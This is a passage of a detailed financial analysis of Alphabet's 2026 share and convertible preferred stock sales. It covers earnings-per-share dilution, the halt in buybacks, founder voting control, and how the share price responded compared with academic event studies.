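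### The effect on earnings per share

Basic earnings per share are profit after preferred dividends, divided by the average number of ordinary shares during the period. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet had net income of $112.2 billion, deducted $86 million for preferred dividends, and divided the rest by 12,151 million shares to get $9.23.

That quarter's results are a poor measure of dilution. The new ordinary shares were outstanding for less than four weeks, so they added only about 26 million to the average share count. Profit was also unusually high because of $99.0 billion in gains on Alphabet's investments in other companies, mainly SpaceX and a private company.

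#### How diluted earnings treat the preferred stock

Companies also report diluted earnings per share, which count shares they may have to issue later. Alphabet's figure for the second quarter was $9.11. To calculate it, Alphabet added 142 million shares for employee awards and 16 million for the preferred stock.

Alphabet accounts for the preferred stock with the "if-converted" method, which treats it as if it had converted into ordinary shares on the day of issue. Alphabet adds those shares to the total and adds the preferred dividends back to profit, since it would not have paid them after conversion. The figure of 16 million shares is consistent with counting the maximum of 54.5 million shares for 26 of the quarter's 91 days.

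Accounting rules allow Alphabet to treat the preferred stock as converted only when doing so lowers earnings per share. A full quarter of preferred dividends costs $301 million, or $5.52 for each of the 54.5 million shares. If Alphabet earns less than $5.52 a share in a quarter, treating the stock as converted would raise its earnings per share, so it must leave those shares out and deduct the dividends.

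This should have happened in the third quarter, when diluted earnings were only $2.12 a share. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives net income of $26.47 billion, of which $26.17 billion was available to ordinary shareholders. The difference is one quarter's preferred dividends.

Diluted earnings per share will therefore leave out the preferred stock's future shares in most quarters until 2029 and instead subtract its dividends, about 2.5 cents a share each quarter. At the third quarter's level of profit, the extra shares would reduce earnings per share by only about one cent, so conversion could slightly raise the reported figure.

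The capped calls do not affect diluted earnings, because the rules exclude options a company has bought on its own shares.

#### How much the sales reduced third-quarter earnings

The 87 million ordinary shares sold in June reduced Alphabet's third-quarter earnings per share by about 1.5 cents. The preferred dividends reduced it by another 2.4 cents, and the third-quarter share sales by less than one cent. The total reduction was about four cents, or 2% of the $2.12 that Alphabet reported.

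Dilution accounts for a small part of the fall in earnings per share from $2.87 a year earlier. Losses on Alphabet's investments in other companies alone reduced third-quarter earnings by 55 cents per share (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*).

The four-cent figure also excludes anything Alphabet earned with the new money. Its operating profit in the first nine months of 2026 was $121 billion. At that rate, its businesses earn about $10.70 a share a year after 19% tax, about 3% of the $350 it received for each new share. If the money from the ordinary shares earns more than 3% a year after tax and depreciation, it will raise operating earnings per share.

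The money raised from the preferred stock must earn a higher return until the stock converts. Alphabet pays $1.2 billion a year in dividends on the stock and had about $18 billion left to spend after fees and the capped calls, so that money must earn about 6.7% a year to cover the dividends.

### Employee shares and the halt in buybacks

Alphabet issues shares to its employees all the time. Until 2026, it more than made up for this by buying back shares.

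| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares at the start | 12,211 million | 12,088 million |
| Issued to employees | 57 million | About 55 million |
| Sold to Berkshire and the public | None | 87 million |
| Bought back | 164 million | None |
| Shares at the end | 12,104 million | 12,230 million |
| Change | −0.9% | +1.2% |

Stopping buybacks changed Alphabet's share count more than the June sales did. If the company had bought back 164 million shares in the first half of 2026, as it did a year earlier, its share count would have fallen slightly even with the June sales. But that would have cost far more than the $28.3 billion it spent a year earlier, because the share price had roughly doubled. At June 2026 prices, $28.3 billion would have bought only about 80 million shares.

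The share count was already rising before June. These totals come from the front pages of Alphabet's quarterly reports and of Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report:

| Date | Shares in all three classes |
|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | 12,241 million |
| October 22, 2025 | 12,067 million |
| January 28, 2026 | 12,097 million |
| April 22, 2026 | 12,116 million |
| July 15, 2026 | 12,230 million |

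Alphabet's total share count fell by 174 million in the year to October 2025, then rose by 163 million over the next nine months. The June sales account for just over half of that rise. By July 2026, Alphabet had almost as many shares as in October 2024.

Buybacks had probably slowed before the end of 2025. PortfolioSavvy's *Common Stock, Shares, Issued of Alphabet Inc*, which uses SEC data, shows the share count rising by 11 million in the last quarter of that year. Employee awards alone would normally have added more than twice as many.

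Alphabet had not resumed buybacks by September 30, the date of its latest accounts. It is unlikely to have done so since if it is still selling shares through the ATM programme. Its next annual report should show whether buybacks have resumed.

### Votes and the founders' control

Page and Brin would still hold a majority of the votes after all four sales. The next table assumes that they keep the Class B shares they held in April and that Alphabet splits the ATM sales evenly between Class A and Class C.

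| Stage | Votes held by all Class B shares | Votes held by Page and Brin |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sales | 58.9% | 52.7% |
| July 15, 2026 | 58.7% | 52.6% |
| After $40 billion of ATM sales at $350 and conversion at the maximum rate | 58.4% | 52.3% |

Even if Alphabet made all the ATM sales in Class A shares, the founders would have about 52% of the votes. To take them below half, Alphabet would have to add about 730 million Class A shares to its July count, or about $255 billion of stock at $350 a share.

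The founders could lose their voting majority much more easily by selling their own shares, because a Class B share goes from ten votes to one when it becomes a Class A share. Selling about 66 million shares, or 9% of what they held in April, would be enough.

The June sales reduced other Class A holders' ownership of the company by 0.7% but their voting power by only 0.3%, because half of the new shares have no votes.

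### Whether the dilution matters

Commentators who called the dilution small mostly agreed on the headline figure. MarketBeat's *Alphabet's $80 Billion Offering* (2026) put it at about 1.8%, roughly the ratio of $80 billion to Alphabet's market value at the time. Morningstar wrote that the headline might suggest a 2% reduction in earnings per share, but the effective risk was less than 1%.

Morningstar reached the lower figure by adjusting for the shares that cover employees' tax and for the capped calls. The first adjustment is valid if employees' unvested awards already count as shares. Including the 321 million unvested at the end of March would bring the starting total to 12,437 million. Relative to that total, the two sales of ordinary shares and the preferred stock dilute existing holders by at most 1.1%, and ATM sales that only replace shares withheld for tax cause no further dilution.

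The adjustment for the capped calls is less justified, because they reduce the number of new shares only if Class A shares are above about $444 when the preferred stock converts. That is higher than Morningstar's own estimate of fair value, and at the late-October price the calls would be worthless. Alphabet also enlarged the public offerings after Morningstar estimated dilution at "less than 1%". Just over 1% is now a better figure, even without the ATM programme.

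Critics were more concerned that Alphabet had gone from buying its shares to selling them. Luke Lango, for example, complained that it was paying for AI with shareholders' money. Rijo likewise asks how long Alphabet will keep funding AI with debt and new stock.

So far, the switch from buying shares to selling them has worked well for shareholders who kept theirs. In the first half of 2025, Alphabet bought 164 million shares at an average of about $173. In June 2026, it sold 87 million at about $350 each, roughly twice what it had paid. The two transactions together left Alphabet with 77 million fewer shares outstanding and about $2 billion more cash, though management may simply have been lucky with the timing.

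The critics have a better case about future dilution. If employees' awards keep vesting at the pace of the first half of 2026 and Alphabet keeps selling shares to cover the tax, the awards and sales together will add about 172 million shares a year, or 1.4%. Over three years, that would dilute existing shareholders by about 4%, twice as much as the four sales announced in June.

Alphabet could prevent this by buying back 172 million shares a year, but that would cost about $49 billion even at the late-October price. Its free cash flow in the 12 months to September was $19.7 billion, according to Rijo. Unless its cash flow recovers or it borrows more, Alphabet cannot afford to keep its share count steady while it spends this much on data centres.

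## How the share price responded

Alphabet's shares fell almost 4% on June 2, the first trading day after the announcement, and recovered most of that over the next two days. They have since fallen much further, and the largest drop came after third-quarter results in October. In late November, buyers who had kept their June purchases were down about 21% on the ordinary shares and 18% on the preferred stock.

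### The first three days

Alphabet announced the sale after the market closed on June 1, so June 2 was the first full day investors could react. The banks priced the public offerings that evening, so June 3 was the first trading day after pricing.

Alphabet's Class A shares closed at about $380 on Friday, May 29, according to StatMuse. They fell about 1% on June 1, before news of the equity raise, although the S&P 500 set a record that day.

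| Close | Class A | Change since June 1 | S&P 500 since June 1 | Nasdaq Composite since June 1 | Class A relative to S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | About $376 | | | | |
| June 2 | $361.85 | −3.8% | +0.1% | Less than +0.1% | −3.9 points |
| June 4 | $372.18 | −1.1% | −0.2% | About −1% | −0.9 points |

The June 1 price is an estimate based on Berkshire's discount. The June 4 price is calculated from Barchart's figures for June 5, when the shares fell 0.98% to close at $368.53.

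The last column is a simple event study, which subtracts the market's move from the share's move to isolate the effect of company news. Class C shares, for which both closing prices are known, show the same result for June 2, falling 3.8% from $372.60 to $358.39. Google Finance estimates that Alphabet's shares tend to move about 1.22 times as much as the market, but allowing for that changes the market-adjusted fall only from 3.9% to 4.0%.

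Alphabet's market value fell by about $173 billion on June 2, from roughly $4.5 trillion. The loss was more than twice the $80 billion the company planned to raise and about three and a half times the $50 billion it collected that month.

Dilution cannot explain a fall of that size. Selling below the market price cost existing shareholders about 10 cents a share, but the price fell by more than $14. All four sales together diluted existing shareholders' ownership by about 2%. Even if investors had expected Alphabet to waste the entire $80 billion, each existing share should have lost only about 2% of its value, but the shares fell by almost twice that.

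By June 4 the market-adjusted loss had shrunk to about $40 billion. That is too small to distinguish from chance, because Alphabet's shares often move 1% on an ordinary day, which changes the company's market value by about $45 billion.

### Why share sales tend to lower prices

The best-known explanation comes from Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf's 1984 paper, *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have*. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 because investors think they are equally likely to be worth $120 or $80. Managers who know the shares are worth $80 help existing shareholders by selling new ones at $100. Managers who know the shares are worth $120 would give away $20 on each new share, so they have a reason not to sell. When a company announces a sale, investors therefore suspect that its shares are worth $80, and the price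 falls.

The same theory predicts that companies will use their own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares last. Alphabet had plenty of cash and could still borrow, so its decision to sell shares might have worried an investor who took the theory seriously. The timing could also have looked suspicious, because Class A shares had risen by about a third in April and closed on June 1 at more than twice their lowest price of the previous 12 months. But they were still about 6% below their record close of $402.38 on May 13, as listed in Profitbridge's *Alphabet*.

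A large sale can also lower the price simply because someone has to buy the new shares. Investors who already own as much Alphabet as they want may need a lower price to take more, and some traders sell ahead of the offering. This effect should fade once investors have bought the new shares, whereas a fall caused by bad news about the company should last.

Finally, investors may dislike the company's plans for the money. They can learn from a share sale that spending will be higher, or cash flow weaker, than they had assumed.

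### How the June fall compares with other sales

Clifford Smith combined the results of earlier event studies in *Investment Banking and the Capital Acquisition Process* (1986). When industrial companies announced a sale of ordinary shares, their share price fell by an average of 3.1% over two days, after adjusting for the market. The average fall was 1.4% when they announced a sale of convertible preferred stock and about 0.3% for ordinary bonds. Using more recent evidence, Espen Eckbo, Ronald Masulis and Øyvind Norli put the average fall for ordinary share sales at about 2% in their survey *Security Offerings* (2007).

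Alphabet's 3.9% fall on June 2 was therefore somewhat larger than average. The fall may have been smaller over June 2 and 3 together, a period closer to the usual two-day window, since the shares had regained about three-quarters of the loss by June 4.

The comparison looks worse for Alphabet after accounting for the size of the sale. Companies in the older studies often increased their share count by 10% or more, while Alphabet planned to add about 2%. *Equity Issues and Offering Dilution* (Asquith and Mullins, 1986) found that industrial companies lost market value equal to about 31% of the money they planned to raise. Alphabet's loss on June 2 was more than 200% of its planned raise. By June 4 it was about 50%, after adjusting for the market's movement.

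Smith's figures for utilities may be a better guide to how investors should have reacted. Utilities' shares fell by only about 0.8% when they announced a sale. Utilities regularly sell shares to pay for power stations and networks that investors already know they are building, so a sale reveals little about whether managers think the shares are overpriced. Alphabet could make a similar argument about its data centres, but it had no recent record of selling shares and had spent years buying them back, so the change of direction gave investors new information.

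### What caused the June moves

Other news explains little of the fall on June 2. No major economic data came out that day, according to Zacks' *Stock Market News for Jun 3, 2026* (2026). Nor were investors abandoning AI companies in general. Associated Press' *Wall Street sets more records thanks to booming AI stocks* (2026) reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise rose 19.5% and the chip company Marvell rose 32.5%. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 6/2/2026* (2026) named Alphabet's share sale as a weight on the market.

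The wider market also does not explain the recovery. Alphabet gained 2.9% over June 3 and 4. The S&P 500 fell 0.7% on June 3 as fighting between the United States and Iran pushed up oil prices, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 6/3/2026* (2026). It rose 0.4% on June 4, but banks and small companies led the gains while some large AI stocks sank (Associated Press, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 6/4/2026*, 2026).

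Worries about capital spending probably played some part. Alphabet did not change its spending guidance when it announced the sale, but raising $80 billion of new equity drew attention to the scale of its plans. Some investors may have concluded that Alphabet would spend more in 2027 than they had assumed. If so, most of them seem to have changed their minds within two days, or others were willing to buy their shares.

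Berkshire's purchase should have helped the share price. *Market Discounts and Shareholder Gains for Placing Equity Privately* (Hertzel and Smith, 1993) found that share prices rose by an average of 1.7% when companies announced private sales of stock. The effect was probably much weaker here, because investors already knew Alphabet well, whereas most companies in such studies are small and obscure. Berkshire was also already a shareholder.

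Hedge funds that bought the preferred stock would have sold ordinary shares short to protect themselves, perhaps $6.8 billion worth if they took half the issue. Such selling can have a large effect on the share price. *Why Are Convertible Bond Announcement Returns Increasingly Negative?* (Eric Duca, Marie Dutordoir and colleagues, 2012) found that the average fall in share price when companies announced convertible bonds grew from under 2% before 2000 to more than 4% in the years that followed, and attributed the change largely to hedge funds' short selling.

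Hedging explains the timing less well in Alphabet's case. A fund normally hedges once it knows how much of the new security it will receive, which was after the close on June 2. If hedging had been the main cause, the shares should have been weakest on June 3. The banks that sold Alphabet its capped calls were probably buying shares at about the same time, but under ordinary volatility assumptions they would have needed perhaps $2 billion of stock, too little to offset the hedge funds' sales.

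Temporary selling before a large offering best explains most of the June 2 fall. It accounts for a drop much larger than the dilution could justify and for a recovery that began as soon as the offering was priced. Relief that investors had ordered enough shares for Alphabet to enlarge the sale may also have helped the recovery. A small lasting loss is possible, but daily prices can't show whether it was 2%, 1% or nothing.

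The commentators who thought the sale was easily manageable were mostly looking at the number of new shares. Critics such as Luke Lango worried more that Alphabet needed shareholders' money, a concern that became much more common in the autumn.

### The price from June to December

| Close | Class A | Change since June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | $359.68 | −0.6% |
| September 24 | $342.36 | −5.4% |
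| October 28 | $324.89 | −10.2% |
| October 29 | $283.82 | −21.6% |
| Latest price as of November 25 | $279.05 | −22.9% |

Alphabet's shares next fell sharply on June 22, three weeks after the announcement, losing nearly 7% during trading. The fall had no obvious connection to the share sale, and RTTNews' *Alphabet Shares Fall As AI Talent Departures And Competitive Concerns Weigh* (2026) attributed it to the loss of AI staff and to competition. The shares recovered part of the loss by the end of the month, when the value of Berkshire's holding implies a price of about $357.

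The S&P 500 also had a poor June, with its first monthly loss after two strong months, and AI stocks swung sharply on worries that they had become too expensive (Choe, 2026, *US stocks rally and claw back some of their losses for June*).

The decline from July to October is harder to attribute to a general market fall. Between June 2 and October 28, Class A shares lost 10% while the S&P 500 gained almost 2%. During that time Alphabet raised its 2026 spending forecast by $15 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt also rose, passing 5.30% in October and reaching its highest level since 2002, according to the Associated Press's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Higher rates tend to hurt companies whose investments will take years to pay off.

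Alphabet published its third-quarter results after the close on October 28. The shares soon fell more than 10% in after-hours trading, from a close of $324.89 to $290.91, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). They closed 12.6% lower the next day, which took about $500 billion off Alphabet's market value. It was the worst day for Class A shares since they began trading more than 20 years earlier.

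The shares fell as low as $264.22 over the following four weeks, according to the price page *Alphabet Inc Class A (GOOGL)*, and were at $279.05 on November 25. They rose about 7% on November 30 (*Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026)). Jake Dollarhide, chief executive of Longbow Asset Management, welcomed that day's rally in AI stocks after what he called a "disjointed, ugly selloff" (Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026)).

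The relief was brief, and Class C shares lost 2.7% on December 2 (*Alphabet Aktie* (2026)). dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026) attributed the fall to renewed concern about Alphabet's AI investment plans. If the shares changed little on the other days, those moves would put Class A at about $290 on December 2. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), technology stocks in the S&P 500 fell more than 3.8% two days later, after reports that OpenAI's revenue was below its target.

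### What the results explain and what the share sale could

From June 2 to November 25, Class A shares fell $82.80. About $37 of the drop came before the third-quarter results, $41 on the day after them, and $5 after that.

The share sale can explain only a small part of the $41. Alphabet reported earnings of $2.12 a share, while analysts had expected about $3.01. The June sales and the new shares sold in the third quarter reduced earnings by about four cents a share. Investors also learned from the results how much stock Alphabet had sold during the quarter, but those sales added only about 0.3% to the share count.

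The results were disappointing in several ways. ABC News' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) reported revenue of $127.58 billion, below the $127.97 billion analysts expected. Earnings per share were only about $2.67 even after excluding a loss of about 55 cents on Alphabet's stakes in other companies. Free cash flow was negative for a second consecutive quarter.

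Investors were probably reacting mostly to the cash flow and what it implied about the coming years. A 0.3% revenue shortfall would not normally make a company's shares fall by an eighth, particularly when its operating profit had risen 30%. The Associated Press linked the fall to doubts about whether Alphabet's huge AI investments would pay off. The wider market did not cause the fall, since four out of five stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day and the index would have gained without Alphabet.

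The $37 fall before the results is harder to break down by cause. Dilution accounts for at most about $8, the loss to existing holders if Alphabet issued all the shares in the June plan and the money raised earned nothing. The ATM sales may also have put some pressure on the price, but they were small relative to normal trading, so most of the fall must have had other causes.

Alphabet's spending led to both the share sale and the later fall in its share price. Without the sale, the company would have had the same data centres to pay for and more debt.

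Share prices also commonly fall after a share sale. Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter (1995) found in *The New Issues Puzzle* that American companies that sold additional shares between 1970 and 1990 returned an average of 7% a year over the next five years, compared with 15% for similar companies that did not. Managers may sell shares when the price is high, as Myers and Majluf's theory suggests, though later researchers have argued that part of the gap reflects differences in risk.

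Alphabet's timing was good. At the late-November price, it would have needed to issue about 110 million ordinary shares instead of 87 million to raise the same amount from Berkshire and the public. This does not show that management expected the fall. Its spending plans were public, and Berkshire, which had advance notice of the sale, bought at nearly the same price as everyone else.

### Where each group of buyers stands

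The table uses the November 25 price of $279.05 for Class A and the November 24 price of $275.23 for Class C, from *Alphabet Inc Class C (GOOG)*. For the preferred stock it uses $39.62, the price quoted a few days earlier, on the assumption that both series trade at that price.

| Buyers | Price paid | Dividends counted | Gain or loss | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkshire | $351.81 (Class A), $348.20 (Class C) | $0.22 a share | −20.8% | −$2.1 billion |
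| Public buyers of ordinary shares | $355.20 (Class A), $351.80 (Class C) | $0.22 a share | −21.5% | −$4.5 billion |
| Preferred stock buyers | $50 | $1.39 a unit | −18.0% | −$3.5 billion |
| Buyers of the third-quarter share sales | $320 to $355, assumed | None | −13% to −21% | −$1.6 billion to −$2.7 billion |

These are paper losses for investors who kept everything they bought and did not hedge. A hedge fund that bought the preferred stock and shorted ordinary shares may have made money. Other investors may have made money by buying in the public offering and selling on June 4, when Class A shares closed almost 5% above the offering price.

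Berkshire's lower price saved it about $100 million compared with the public offering price, which is small next to the roughly $2 billion its new shares have since lost in value.

Most of the losses were specific to Alphabet. By December 4, the S&P 500 was about 4% below its June 2 close and the Nasdaq Composite was about 10% below. At a Class A price of $290, which is probably closer to the early December price, public buyers would have been down about 18%.

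Buyers of the preferred stock have received only two of its twelve dividend payments, so the 6.25% dividend has protected them less than one might expect. That protection should grow as they receive more payments. Class A shares would have to rise about 27% from $279.05 for public buyers to recover the price they paid. A preferred holder who keeps the stock until it converts in 2029 would need a rise of only about 4% to break even, counting all the dividends.
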